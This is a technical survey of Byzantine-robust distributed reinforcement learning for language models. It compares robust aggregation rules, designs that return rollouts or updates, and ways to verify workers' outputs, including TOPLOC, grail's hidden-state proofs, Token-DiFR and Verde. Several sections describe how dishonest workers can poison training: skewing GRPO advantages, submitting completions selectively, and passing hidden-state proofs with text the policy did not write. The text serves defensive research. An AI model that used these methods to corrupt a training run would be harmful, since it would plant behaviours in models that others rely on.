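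The proof of the lower bound uses an attack that would be impossible with poisoned data alone. Suppose no honestly computed gradient can have a norm above 1. Three of the six honest workers send 1 and three send −1, so their average is 0 and their variance is 1. The four attackers all send 2.06. Those four values and two of the honest 1s have a variance of only 0.25, so SMEA selects them and returns their average, 1.71. If the attackers had to compute their gradients from data, they could send at most 1, so SMEA could return at most 1.

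The attackers also watch the honest messages and change their behavior if they detect a particular change in one honest example, so that example determines the direction of training. Attackers who committed to a dataset in advance could not respond this way, but they could still exploit the rule's sensitivity, since a tiny change in one honest gradient can make SMEA select a different set of workers.

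When fewer than a third of workers are dishonest, poisoned data and arbitrary vectors may do harm of the same order. With one dishonest worker in ten, the harm is 0.11 from poisoned data and at most 0.33 from arbitrary vectors. But the best lower bound for arbitrary vectors is $f/(n-2f) = 0.125$, close to the figure for poisoned data. Boudou and colleagues suspect that this bound is the true rate for gradient descent with SMEA. In their numerical tests with 15 workers, arbitrary vectors did more damage for every number of attackers from one to seven, but a constant factor could explain that.

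It is unclear how much this gap matters for reinforcement learning. Boudou and colleagues assume that honest workers collect their data before training begins. The 2024 finding that the two kinds of attack cause equal training errors assumes fresh samples at every step, and in that setting their effects on new data are also comparable. In reinforcement learning, rollouts are fresh at every round, but the prompts usually come from a fixed set (INTELLECT-2's had 285,000 tasks). The gap therefore matters most for how well a policy handles prompts it never trained on.

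### When plain averaging beats a robust rule

A trainer that already limits each worker's contribution may not need a robust rule. *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li et al., 2024) studies dishonest workers that give false labels to genuine inputs and then compute their gradients correctly. These gradients are at most a distance $A$ from the true one. When a share $\delta$ of workers is poisoned, plain averaging leaves a permanent error of order $\delta^2 A^2$. For a robust rule, the error depends on $\xi$, the greatest distance between an honest worker's gradient and the honest average.

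When honest workers' data differ enough, $A$ is at most on the order of $\xi$, and plain averaging is as good as any possible method that doesn't know which workers are honest. The table shows the errors in this case, without constants. Centred clipping limits each vector's distance from a reference point, and FABA repeatedly drops the vector farthest from the average.

| Combining rule | Permanent error | With 30% poisoned |
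|---|---|---|
| Plain average | $\delta^2\xi^2$ | $0.09\,\xi^2$ |
| Centred clipping | $\delta\xi^2$ | $0.30\,\xi^2$ |
| Trimmed mean | $\delta^2\xi^2/(1-2\delta)^2$ | $0.56\,\xi^2$ |
| FABA | $\delta^2\xi^2/(1-3\delta)^2$ | $9\,\xi^2$ |

A robust rule does badly here because it flags honest workers whose data is unusual. If only one worker has pictures of the digit 7, its gradient looks like an outlier, and removing it harms the model more than the false labels would have.

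Peng and colleagues tested the rules with one poisoned worker in ten. In one attack, that worker changed each label to whichever one the current model considered least likely, so the false labels adapted during training. When each worker held a different class of images, plain averaging was the best rule for all three kinds of model tested, although every rule's performance dropped. When all workers drew from the same data, most rules did well, but averaging did noticeably worse than the rest for the simplest model.

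The rollout design supplies the limit $A$ that plain averaging needs if the trainer computes the advantages and clips the ratios. The case for plain averaging is then stronger when workers do different tasks, such as writing code and solving geometry problems, because their honest gradients will differ greatly and a robust rule may discard useful ones. It is much weaker when all workers draw prompts from the same pool, because their honest gradients then differ only by sampling noise. The limit must also be reasonably tight, since an $A$ hundreds of times as long as a typical honest gradient would satisfy the theorem but provide no useful protection.

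### A worker that adapts every round

Bose and Lessard (2025) note in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* that attackers who can react during training, as rollout workers can, may do significantly more damage than those who act once at the start. They develop a way to compute guaranteed limits on that damage, motivated by the case of learning from untrusted users' feedback.

Where a rollout worker falls between a data poisoner and a Byzantine worker depends on who sets the reward.

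| Attacker | Sends vectors no data could produce | Chooses labels or rewards | Adapts during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byzantine worker | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rollout worker that reports rewards | No | Yes | Yes |
| Rollout worker that the trainer scores | No | Only through the text | Yes |
| Data poisoner | No | Yes | No |

A worker that reports its own rewards can do everything a data poisoner can, and more. Where the training error is of the same order for data poisoners and Byzantine workers, it must be of that order for this worker too. If the trainer scores the rollouts instead, the worker has less freedom than a data poisoner in one respect and more in another. It might do less damage than either standard model predicts, but the theorems do not establish whether it does.

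Adapting seems to harm stability less than sending oversized vectors does. Boudou and colleagues' proof for poisoned data compares two training runs that differ in one honest example. SMEA leaves out $f$ workers in each run, so the runs share at least $n-2f$ selected workers. Attackers who adapt may send different gradients in the two runs, so only the shared honest workers, of whom there are at least $n-3f$, still behave predictably. This leaves up to $2f$ unpredictable gradients in each run instead of $f$. If none is longer than the honest limit, the extra instability at most doubles and remains of order $f/(n-f)$.

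In the update design, a trainer could impose a similar limit by shortening or rejecting vectors that are too long, and Boudou and colleagues suggest capping the length of the combined update. The trainer would have to choose the limit without seeing the rollouts, and a vector of acceptable length could still point in any direction. To restrict the direction too, the trainer needs assurance that each vector came from data. Boudou and colleagues propose zero-knowledge proofs, which would let workers show cryptographically that they computed their updates correctly without revealing the data. In the rollout design, the trainer gets the same assurance by computing the gradient itself.

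## Which guarantees carry over from one design to the other?

A trainer that holds the workers' rollouts can compute the gradients the workers would have sent and combine them with any robust rule. Guarantees about updates therefore carry over to rollouts if the honest gradients still meet the guarantees' assumptions. In an open network, several of those assumptions fail, but the trainer can often make them hold again. Most guarantees about rollouts do not carry over to updates.

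### Simulating the update design

Suppose worker $i$ returns a batch of rollouts $D_i$, and let $g(D_i)$ be the average policy gradient of that batch. If the worker is honest, $g(D_i)$ is the vector it would have sent in the update design. If it is dishonest, $g(D_i)$ is some vector or other, and a Byzantine worker was already free to send any vector. The trainer can therefore compute

$$F\big(g(D_1), \dots, g(D_n)\big)$$

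for a robust rule $F$, and a theorem that holds whatever $f$ dishonest workers send also holds for this output. This simulation argument needs only the definition of a Byzantine worker.

A trainer could run FedPG-BR without receiving gradients from the workers. It would collect $B$ rollouts from each worker, compute and average that worker's gradients itself, and then filter the averages as usual. The filter of Zhang and colleagues works similarly, since the trainer computes a gradient for every sample and removes the outliers.

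The reverse simulation fails because a trainer that receives only the average gradient cannot recover the individual rollouts, so it cannot drop a bad one or check a single answer. For example, two rollouts with gradients of +5 and −5 have the same average as two with gradients of zero.

Suppose 100 workers each produce 100 rollouts using the same faulty game server, which corrupts one rollout per worker. If the trainer receives the rollouts, 1% of its data is corrupted, a case that the analysis of Zhang and colleagues covers. If it receives only the policy updates, all 100 are corrupted, so the theorems about robust rules for combining updates do not apply.

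One exception is Weighted-Clique, the rule of Chen and colleagues. It needs only the average and size of each worker's batch, so it gives the same result whether workers report these honestly or the trainer computes them from raw data.

The simulation requires much more memory but little extra computation. A trainer that receives rollouts computes all their gradients anyway, but it normally adds them to one running total. A robust rule needs a separate total for each worker. For a model the size of INTELLECT-2's, each total takes up 64 gigabytes at two bytes per number, so 100 workers need 6.4 terabytes. Comparing every pair of totals takes about $5 \times 10^{14}$ operations, which is negligible next to the roughly $3 \times 10^{18}$ needed to compute the gradients of 4,096 rollouts of 4,000 tokens each.

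Dividing the batch among workers also makes each worker's gradient noisier. If ten workers shared INTELLECT-2's 4,096 rollouts per round, each would supply about 410. If three of them were dishonest, each worker would have to supply about 2,050 rollouts for FedPG-BR's corrected bound to be meaningful. The guarantee carries over, but with 410 rollouts per worker it is useless even in its original design.

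### Counting workers or counting rollouts

Most theorems about updates assume a limit on the share of dishonest workers, while Zhang and colleagues assume a limit on the share of corrupted rollouts. These shares can be very different because some workers produce far more rollouts than others. Templar Research's *grail-v0* describes an open network that trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on workers' rollouts, in windows of about six minutes. A worker with one A100 graphics card and the default software produced about 128 rollouts per window, while the top worker produced more than 7,000, about 55 times as many.

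Suppose a network has 99 default workers and one top worker. If only the top worker is dishonest, it makes up 1% of the workers but supplies 36% of the rollouts. If the network instead has 98 default workers and two top workers, and only the top workers are dishonest, they make up 2% of the workers and supply 53% of the rollouts.

Uneven output also violates FedPG-BR's assumption that every worker averages the same number of rollouts. The gradient from a default worker, which averages 128 rollouts, would be about 7.4 times as noisy as the gradient from the top worker, which averages 7,000. A filter strict enough for the top worker would reject many honest default workers, while one loose enough for default workers would let a dishonest top worker shift its gradient far more than noise at its batch size could explain.

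A trainer that holds the rollouts can even out the batches. It could cut the top worker's rollouts into 54 blocks of 128 and treat each block as a separate worker. The top worker would then have 54 votes out of 153, so the guarantee would depend on the share of dishonest rollouts.

Dahan and Levy (2025), in *Weight for Robustness*, develop this idea for training in which fast workers send more updates than slow ones. They require dishonest workers to send less than half of the updates, however many workers there are. Their robust rules give each worker a weight, and they suggest weights based on batch size as another use. If $\lambda$ is the dishonest share of the total weight, their weighted median has a coefficient of

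$$\left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{1-2\lambda}\right)^2$$

In the network of 100, this is 1.01 if one default worker is dishonest and 5.0 if the top worker is.

Weighted-Clique is more cautious and caps large batches. If up to ten of the 100 workers may be dishonest, the top worker's 7,000 rollouts count as only 128, which wastes 35% of the network's output. Chen and colleagues prove that some such waste is unavoidable. Even if a few honest workers had unlimited data, no method could use it to make the error very small, because the workers with the most data might be the dishonest ones.

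Capping only works if owners can't register false identities. The table shows what happens if the owner of the dishonest top worker splits the same 7,000 rollouts among several identities.

| Identities registered | Share of all identities | Share of all rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 36% |
| 55 | 36% | 36% |
| 7,000 | 99% | 36% |

A network where identities are free to create should weight them by their rollouts, because that rule is unaffected in the last row, where giving each identity one vote fails completely.

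Templar Research uses pay to discourage false identities. A worker's score is proportional to the fourth power of its share of the rollouts, so splitting into two equal identities cuts the owner's total score to an eighth. This should deter people who want money, but not an attacker willing to give up the pay. The scoring rule also encourages uneven output. The top worker's score is about nine million times a default worker's, so small workers have almost no financial reason to take part.

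As with INTELLECT-2's filter, the share of rollouts from dishonest workers can rise when the trainer chooses which rollouts to use. Each grail window produces three to four times as many rollouts as the trainer can process, so the trainer keeps the groups with the highest scores, which favour high reward per token and varied advantages. A dishonest worker could aim for a high score by mixing short correct answers with failures. If it supplied 10% of the groups and the trainer kept all of that worker's groups, they would make up 30% to 40% of the training batch. Any limit on the dishonest share therefore has to hold for the batch after this selection.

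### Advantages that depend on other workers

Theorems about robust rules assume that attackers cannot influence the honest vectors. This assumption is reasonable in the update design if each worker computes advantages from its own completions, but it is false when the trainer applies GRPO to groups that several workers share.

Suppose four workers each supply three of the 12 completions for a prompt, and four completions are correct. The correct ones have an advantage of +1.41 and the others −0.71. One worker, which had one correct completion, replaces all three of its completions with correct but poisoned ones. Six of the 12 are now correct, so the advantages become +1 and −1. The dishonest worker supplies a quarter of the completions but gets half of the positive weight.

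A worker that adds three poisoned completions to a group of nine honest ones also changes the weights of the honest ones. The three honest successes lose 29% of their weight, and the six honest failures count 41% more. On a harder prompt, where all nine honest completions fail, the three poisoned ones would each have an advantage of +1.73 and together hold all of the positive weight.

If the trainer then computes one gradient per worker and applies a robust rule, the rule's guarantee still holds, because it holds for any set of vectors. But the guarantee is only that the output stays near the average of the honest vectors, which the attacker has already altered.

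The alteration is milder if the attacker can't see the honest completions before choosing its own. Its rewards then shift the baseline independently of the honest workers' actions, which leaves the direction of the expected gradient unchanged. The size and noise of the honest gradients still change, and dividing by the group's standard deviation introduces a further dependence on the honest workers' actions.

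Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization*, show that GRPO's gradient is a U-statistic, which here means an average over pairs of completions. Without the division by the standard deviation, completions $j$ and $k$ contribute

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(r_j - r_k)\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o_j) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o_k)\big)$$

A group of 12 completions has 66 pairs. A worker who supplies three of the completions can affect 30 of the pairs, or 45%, but not the other 36. In general, a small share $\varepsilon$ of the completions appears in about $2\varepsilon$ of the pairs, so the corrupted share of pairs is at most double the corrupted share of completions. Because the pairs overlap, a theorem that assumes independent samples does not apply to them directly.

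The dependence does little harm when all workers are honest. Zhou and colleagues prove that GRPO's performance approaches that of an ideal method that knows the true expected reward for each prompt. Their proof assumes that the completions are independent samples from the policy, an assumption that poisoned completions violate.

The trainer can restore independence by computing advantages separately for each worker, but this wastes data when workers supply only a few completions per prompt. If each completion has a one-in-three chance of success, a worker's three completions all get the same reward a third of the time and provide no signal. For a full group of 12, this happens less than 1% of the time. The trainer can instead measure every completion against a success rate estimated from its own rollouts. Vertical assignment also keeps honest workers' advantages independent, but gives dishonest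 workers full control of their own groups.

### Rollouts from older weights

FedPG-BR requires every honest worker to run the weights the trainer has just published. In a network that never pauses, the trainer has usually updated those weights by the time the rollouts arrive.

In the earlier example, the policy chooses between two actions, one of which earns a reward. If the workers' copy chooses the rewarded action 1% of the time and the trainer's newer copy chooses it 2% of the time, the true gradient for the newer copy is $0.02 \times 0.98 = 0.0196$. But the workers' rollouts contain only half as many successes as the newer copy would produce, so the gradient the trainer computes from them averages 0.0098. A robust rule can't detect this error because all the honest workers' rollouts have the same bias.

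The usual importance weight, the ratio of a rollout's new probability to its old one, makes each success count double here, which corrects the average. But the variance is about twice what it would be with fresh rollouts. Since robust rules let attackers shift the combined update by a fixed number of standard deviations, attackers can shift it about 40% further.

Long completions make this much worse, because the per-token ratios are multiplied together. If the new policy gives each of 1,000 tokens a 1% higher probability, the ratio is about 21,000. Templar Research instead uses a length-normalised ratio, which would be 1.01 here. This limits the noise but corrects for very little of the change in the policy, so the honest gradients no longer meet the theorems' requirement of being right on average.

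Stale rollouts can still work well. In a single grail experiment, the policy learned about as fast from rollouts up to eight training steps old as it did from fresh ones in a comparison run. *GEPO* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that long delays made the ratios more variable and training less stable. Its remedy, which bases the weights on group averages, lost only 3% of performance when delays reached 1,800 seconds. Neither result shows how well a robust rule works against dishonest workers when the rollouts are stale.

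A trainer that keeps its old weights can recover part of the guarantee by computing each rollout's gradient at the weights that produced it and applying the robust rule only to rollouts from the same version. The honest vectors then all estimate the same gradient, the one at those older weights. If the gradient changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance the weights move, and they have since moved a distance $d$, the delay adds an error of at most $Ld$. Grail's schedule suits this method because all the rollouts in a window are supposed to come from one published version.

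Dahan and Levy's theorem covers delays and dishonest workers together, with an error that shrinks toward zero as honest data accumulate. But it applies to convex problems with a fixed source of data, and it assumes that a worker's delay does not depend on its data. Rollouts violate that last assumption too, since long completions take longer to generate. Tyurin and colleagues give guarantees for delayed policy gradients, but they analyze efficiency, not attacks.

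### Workers with different tasks

Honest workers that do different tasks have different gradients even without noise, and this gives attackers more room to hide. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, calculate how much. They allow the variance between honest workers' exact gradients to be as large as

$$G^2 + B^2\,\|\nabla \mathcal{L}\|^2$$

where $\nabla \mathcal{L}$ is the honest average and $B$ is now a measure of how much workers differ, not a batch size. Most earlier work on robust rules used only the constant $G^2$. That rules out even ordinary least-squares regression, because the differences there can grow without limit. With the extra term, no method can guarantee a useful result unless

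$$\frac{f}{n} < \frac{1}{2 + B^2}$$

The limit is one half only if $B$ is zero. Below it, the unavoidable error is still at least $\frac{1}{8\mu} \cdot \frac{f}{n-(2+B^2)f}\, G^2$, where $\mu$ again measures how steeply the loss rises.

Suppose honest workers divide equally among $k$ unrelated tasks, whose gradients have the same length and are at right angles. The variance between the workers' gradients is then $k-1$ times the squared length of the average gradient. If $G$ is zero, $B^2$ must be $k-1$, and the tolerable share of dishonest workers falls to $1/(k+1)$, which is a third for two tasks and a tenth for nine.

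A simple count gives the same answer. At a share of $1/(k+1)$, there are as many dishonest workers in total as honest workers on any one task. The dishonest workers can pose as the only workers on a task of their own, so the trainer can't tell which group to ignore.

These are worst cases. Allouah and colleagues also trained a regression model with three dishonest workers and seven honest ones, each of which had a single, different data point. A robust rule succeeded, which the older theory could not explain.

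Rollouts show the trainer which prompts each worker answered, so it can compare gradients among workers on the same task, such as coding or geometry, where honest gradients are similar. For the guarantee to hold, dishonest workers must then be a minority within every task, not just in the network as a whole. An attacker could take over the least popular task by sending all its machines there.

If workers draw their prompts at random from one pool, their gradients agree on average and differ only by chance. How the work is assigned still affects how much they differ. *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning* (2026) separates the error in GRPO's gradient into variance between prompts and variance among completions of the same prompt. In experiments by Blagoev and colleagues, four workers shared 32 prompts with 12 completions per prompt, so each worker wrote 96 completions. Under vertical assignment,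 a worker wrote all 12 completions for eight prompts, while under horizontal assignment it wrote three completions for each of the 32 prompts.

Suppose both kinds of variance equal 1 and the trainer uses a fixed baseline. Under vertical assignment, the variance of a worker's gradient is $1/8 + 1/96 = 0.135$. Under horizontal assignment, all workers answer the same prompts, so differences between prompts affect them equally and the variance between workers is $1/96 = 0.010$. The standard deviation is 3.6 times smaller, and so is the error that a robust rule allows. Horizontal assignment is therefore better for a robust rule, provided the trainer does not compute advantages across workers.

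### Several local steps

The trainer could in principle also simulate a worker that takes many training steps before it reports. It would compute the worker's first step from its first batch of rollouts, use the resulting weights to check the second batch, and so on. But it would need a separate copy of the model and optimizer for each worker. The simulation also wouldn't save any work, because the workers would have to do all the same training themselves to generate the later batches.

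The main benefit of local steps for robustness is the reduction in noise that Allouah and colleagues proved. A trainer can get this benefit without local steps by collecting larger batches from one set of weights, and the usual theorems about single gradients then apply.

If the trainer takes several steps on the same rollouts, its weights depend on those rollouts after the first step, so the gradients it computes from them are no longer independent estimates. The trainer can avoid this by splitting the rollouts into separate batches and using each batch once. The only problem left is that the rollouts come from older weights.

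Some guarantees about updates also rely on workers' histories. Averaging a worker's gradients over many rounds reduces their noise and makes a small, persistent bias easier to detect. Allouah and colleagues left this technique out because a federated worker may take part in only a few rounds, as may a worker in an open network. A trainer that receives rollouts can maintain the running averages itself, which takes 64 gigabytes per worker for a model like INTELLECT-2's, but it still needs workers to stay in the network and keep the same identities.

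### Larger networks and better policies

Fan and colleagues prove that honest workers help each other learn faster. To bring the squared length of the gradient down to $\epsilon$, each worker needs a number of rollouts of order

$$\frac{1}{\epsilon^{5/3}}\left(\frac{1}{n^{2/3}} + \alpha^{4/3}\right)$$

where $\alpha$ is the dishonest share. Adding workers shrinks only the first term in the brackets. The two terms are equal when $n = 1/\alpha^2$, so beyond that point a larger network helps little. Ignoring constants, this is about 100 workers if 10% are dishonest, and only 11 if 30% are.

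The online algorithm of Chen and colleagues has the same turning point, although it estimates the values of actions instead of computing policy gradients. Its average loss per rollout is proportional to $1/\sqrt{n} + \alpha$, and the two terms are equal at $n = 1/\alpha^2$. The speed-up and its limit seem to depend more on the share of dishonest workers than on what the workers send.

FedPG-BR is guaranteed only to reach a policy where the gradient is small, whereas the algorithms of Chen and colleagues are guaranteed to approach the best policy in small environments. Their online algorithm does this using workers' averages for each state and action instead of raw rollouts, so its guarantee does not extend to workers that send policy gradients.

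The table applies these results to reinforcement learning. The entries in the rollout column, except the one on near-optimal policies, are for a trainer that computes one gradient per worker and combines the gradients with a robust rule. These guarantees do not apply to a trainer that averages all the rollouts that pass its checks.

| Guarantee | Workers return updates | Workers return rollouts |
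|---|---|---|
| Tolerates just under half dishonest | Holds with conditions: stable identities and one shared task | Holds with conditions: one shared task, and either stable identities or weights based on rollouts |
| Bounded influence on the combined update | Holds | Holds with conditions: advantages do not depend on other workers |
| Convergence to a small gradient | Holds with conditions: current weights, equal batches and bounded noise | Holds with conditions: the same, plus independent advantages; unproved for GRPO with shared groups |
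| Speed-up with more workers | Holds with conditions: up to about $1/\alpha^2$ workers | Holds with conditions: the same limit, plus the conditions for convergence |
| Near-optimal policy | Unproved for policy gradients | Holds with conditions: few enough states to list, and under a third of workers dishonest |
| Generalization to new prompts | Unproved: the stability results cover supervised learning | Unproved: the same, and workers can also adapt their data each round |

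## What can be checked before contributions are combined?

Robust rules limit how far dishonest workers can move the policy, but a trainer can also try to catch those workers before using their contributions. This is much easier with rollouts than with policy updates. A validator can check a completion faster than a worker can generate it, while checking a gradient exactly takes as much computation as producing it and also requires the rollouts.

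### Why rollouts are cheap to check

A language model generates one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. The hardware has to read the model's weights from memory for every token, which takes longer than the arithmetic. A validator already has the whole text, so it can process all the tokens in a single forward pass. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) puts the speedup at three to five times. Jaghouar and colleagues report that INTELLECT-2's validators could work up to 100 times as fast as its workers. The estimates probably differ because a machine that generates many completions at once reads the weights less often per token.

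The forward pass gives the validator the model's hidden states and the probability that the policy assigns to each token. The other parts of a rollout are easier to check. If a seed (a number that fixes the outcome of a random draw) determines the worker's prompts, the validator can repeat the draw. For many tasks, the validator can also recompute the reward.

Validators can't check a rollout by running the policy again and looking for identical text. Computers round after every addition, so graphics cards that add the same numbers in a different order get slightly different results. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which one model answered the same prompt 1,000 times, always choosing the most likely token, and produced 80 different completions. A useful check has to allow for this variation and still detect when a different model was used.

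### INTELLECT-2's checks

INTELLECT-2's workers had to send a compact record of their hidden states with each completion, using a method that Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues introduced in *TOPLOC* (2025). Every 32 tokens, the worker finds the 128 largest values in the model's last hidden state and encodes their positions and sizes in 258 bytes as the coefficients of a polynomial. The method uses large values because rounding affects them least.

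The validator recomputes the hidden states and compares them with the record. It accepts small differences in the digits and allows up to 38 of the 128 values to have the wrong exponent, the part of a number that sets its scale. In tests with different graphics cards and software, honest runs had at most 28 exponent mismatches. A short hidden instruction to praise tacos caused at least 67 mismatches, and using a different model caused at least 125. Producing the records slowed INTELLECT-2's workers by about 1%.

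Ong and colleagues warn that small changes to a model's weights are much harder to detect. In reinforcement learning, successive versions of a policy differ only slightly, so a worker might be able to use weights from an earlier round without failing the check.

INTELLECT-2's validators also checked the text for signs that a worker had cut a completion short. Each completion had to reach the maximum length or stop where the policy gave stopping a probability above 0.1. This rule rejects some honest workers' completions, because a model occasionally stops at an unlikely point. The validators also checked the probabilities that the policy assigned to the chosen tokens. These cluster near 1 when the policy wrote the text, but a second cluster appears near 0 when a smaller model wrote it.

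To stop workers from picking easy tasks, the system chose each worker's prompts with a seed. The seed was the worker's address multiplied by the training step, plus the number of files the worker had already submitted for that step. A worker could not skip hard prompts by withholding a file, because it would get the same prompts again. Someone who controlled many addresses could still choose among the prompts those addresses drew.

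The check on rewards for code was the weakest. Workers computed these rewards themselves, and the values only had to fall within preset bounds. To recompute them, a validator would have to run untrusted programs in a secure environment, which is harder than comparing a mathematics answer with a known one.

Only files that passed validation reached the trainer. Validators checked a random subset of the data, usually within a minute, and a worker whose file failed was removed from the network and fined. Random checks are good at catching workers that cheat repeatedly. If validators check one file in ten, a worker that falsifies every file has a 12% chance of submitting 20 without being caught. But a worker that falsifies only one file has a 90% chance of going undetected, which may be enough for a saboteur who doesn't care about being paid.

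### What grail's hidden-state proofs missed

Templar Research's grail network uses a smaller record of the hidden states. The validator challenges 16 token positions in a completion. For each one, the worker takes the 32 largest values in the hidden state, rounds them to coarse levels, multiplies them by shared random coefficients, and adds the results into a sum that fits in four bytes. The validator computes its own sum and accepts a small difference. It allows slightly more later in the text because rounding errors build up.

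Templar Research calculates that a worker guessing all 16 sums would succeed about once in $2^{148}$ attempts. This assumes that every possible sum is equally likely, but a sum of 32 random terms tends to be close to zero. If the coefficients are uniformly distributed and the tolerance is at its loosest, a worker that always sends zero passes each position at least 1.3% of the time. It would pass all 16 about once in $2^{100}$ attempts, which is still too rare for guessing to be practical.

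Early in grail's deployment, some dishonest workers produced all or part of a completion by other means and then ran the correct model over the finished text. The proofs passed because the hidden states were genuine. In one version of this manipulation, completions became much shorter because the altered text revealed the answer and the model no longer had to work it out.

A hidden-state proof shows that the right model processed a text, but not that the model wrote it. Karvonen and colleagues make the same criticism of TOPLOC and similar methods, and Ong and colleagues acknowledge that TOPLOC can't detect when a cheaper model generated the tokens. The distinction matters for training because the policy gradient is an average over text that the policy itself produced.

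Templar Research responded by testing the probabilities of the chosen tokens, as INTELLECT-2 did. Of the statistics it tried, the 10th percentile, and in harder cases the median, best separated honest completions from manipulated ones. The validator applies the test to the whole completion and separately to its opening, where workers had tended to make their changes. Both statistics summarise many tokens, so a short insertion after the opening may barely change them.

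The penalty for failing each test depends on how often that test flags honest work. Honest workers essentially never fail the hidden-state proof, so a single failure brings an immediate ban of about two hours. The token test sometimes flags honest completions, so a worker gets the same ban only if a large share of its sampled completions fail within one six-minute window.

grail's validators also recompute rewards and reject any that don't match, which closes the largest gap in INTELLECT-2's checks. But grail's trainer doesn't wait for the validators. It trains on the rollouts from one window during the next, while validation is still running, and relies on taking them only from workers with a good record. A trusted worker that starts cheating can therefore influence one window of training, or about three updates in Templar Research's main experiment. The ban that follows lasts about 20 windows.

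Templar Research found that this delay did not destabilise learning, which is reassuring about sabotage but not about planted behaviours. Whenever a ban arrives, the trainer could return to weights saved before the window, but it would then have to repeat about three updates.

### Proving that the policy chose the tokens

Even a strict test of token probabilities doesn't prevent selective submission. A worker could honestly generate a hundred completions and submit only ten that it selects. The policy generated all ten, so each could pass every test described so far, but together they are a biased sample.

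Karvonen and colleagues' main method, Token-DiFR, removes most of this freedom by fixing the randomness in advance. Language models commonly choose a token by adding random noise to each candidate's score and taking the highest total:

$$z_i = \ell_i + T g_i$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the model's score for token $i$, $g_i$ is the noise, and $T$ is the temperature, which controls how random the text is. If the worker and the validator generate the noise from the same seed, they should nearly always choose the same token.

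Suppose two candidates have scores of 2.0 and 1.0, the temperature is 1, and the seed gives noise of 0.3 and 1.8. The totals are 2.3 and 2.8, so the worker must choose the second candidate, even though it is less likely. If the worker submits the first, the validator records a discrepancy of 0.5. An honest worker can also produce a discrepancy when two totals are so close that rounding changes which is higher. The validator checks each token using the worker's own earlier tokens as context, so one such discrepancy doesn't affect the checks on later tokens.

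In tests, over 98% of tokens matched exactly, and the rest usually had only two or three plausible alternatives. The method almost perfectly distinguished a model from a compressed version of itself within 300 tokens. It requires no data from the worker beyond the text. But mixed hardware makes it less sensitive. For one model, differences between two types of graphics card made it hard to detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0.

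The standard version averages discrepancies over many tokens, which works well for detecting a wrong model or setting. A planted phrase would cause a few large discrepancies in an otherwise normal completion, so a validator should also examine the largest discrepancies. Karvonen and colleagues describe variants that give rare, large discrepancies more weight.

*TensorCommitments* (2026) presents a method that reduces the computation needed for other parts of the check. A validator without a graphics card can check a 13-billion-parameter model in 12 milliseconds, about 0.1% of the time the model took to generate its answer. The method detected 96% of attacks in the paper's tests, compared with 83% for TOPLOC. But it also relies on records of internal states, so it has the same difficulty showing where the text came from.

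*IMMACULATE* (2026) describes random audits for companies that keep their models secret. The company commits to its model's scores as it answers, and an auditor can later demand a cryptographic proof that these scores are close enough to the promised model's. An open network publishes its weights to the workers, so its validators can recompute the scores directly. A shared seed would fix a more serious weakness in open reinforcement learning than either of these newer methods does.

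### Recomputing an update

To check a policy update exactly, a validator has to recompute it. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) shows how to do this when no trusted party has the hardware to train the model. The trainer gives the same job to at least two workers. If their results differ, a referee settles the dispute in stages.

1. The workers send short fingerprints, called hashes, of the weights they had at various points in training.
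2. The referee finds the first interval in which the hashes diverge, and the workers rerun that interval with more frequent records, until they have narrowed the dispute to one training step.
3. The workers send hashes for each operation in that step, such as a matrix multiplication, and the referee finds the first one on which they disagree.
4. The referee recomputes that operation and rejects the worker that got it wrong.

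The accepted result is correct if at least one worker is honest, which is a weaker requirement than an honest majority. If all the workers collude, the referee has no honest result to compare with theirs.

The workers' results must agree to the last bit, so Arun and colleagues wrote software that performs additions in a fixed order. With this software, training a 1-billion-parameter model took 67% longer on one type of graphics card. Two workers together therefore do about 3.3 times the original work, whereas a cryptographic proof requires at least 10,000 times. The software supports only 32-bit arithmetic on a single graphics card per worker, which rules out most large language model training.

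Repeating a worker's job is harder in reinforcement learning because the training data consists of rollouts, which workers must first generate. If the two workers generate rollouts separately, they must produce exactly the same tokens, and both must do the part of the job that takes the most computation. With INTELLECT-2's proportions, this raises the total from 5.5 units of computation to 11, not counting the extra time the slower software takes. If the first worker hands over its rollouts, repeating only the training step raises the total to 6.5, plus the computation needed to check the rollouts. But a trainer with enough hardware could then compute the gradient itself and wouldn't need the worker's version.

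A perfect match also shows only that the worker computed the gradient correctly from its data. If a worker forged its rollouts but computed the gradient from them correctly, Verde would confirm its update, so the network would still need the checks on rollouts.

Checking a random sample of updates takes less computation than checking them all. *Secure Distributed Training at Scale* (Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues, 2021) presents a system in which workers audit each other without a trusted trainer. Public seeds determine which data each worker uses, and each worker publishes a hash of its gradient. After every step, a shared random draw selects some workers as validators and assigns each validator a worker to check. The validator recomputes that worker's gradient instead of producing one of its own. If it reports a mismatch, everyone repeats the calculation and bans whichever party lied.

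Gorbunov and colleagues tested this on image classification with 16 workers, seven of them malicious. With two validators per step, which used an eighth of the computing power, training recovered from every attack they tried. A worker that attacks at every step then has about a 7.5% chance per step of being checked by an honest validator, so it lasts about 13 steps on average.

These audits require everyone to have the same data. In reinforcement learning, workers would have to share their rollouts or regenerate them exactly from a seed. A single rounding difference would change the hash and make an honest worker appear dishonest.

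*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) makes each audit smaller. It divides a fine-tuning job into blocks of layers and training steps, records the values that pass between blocks, and recomputes selected blocks inside secure hardware. Like Verde, it can confirm the arithmetic but can't show that the rollouts were generated honestly.

When a model is too large for one worker, even computing a gradient takes several machines, each holding some of the layers. *SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) puts trusted validators between the machines to compare the numbers passing through with a running average from earlier steps. This avoids repeating any computation, and it worked in training runs with up to 176 workers. It caught strong attacks more often than weak ones, much as a robust rule would. It needs an initial period in which all the workers are honest, which an open network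 can't guarantee.

### Judging an update by what it does

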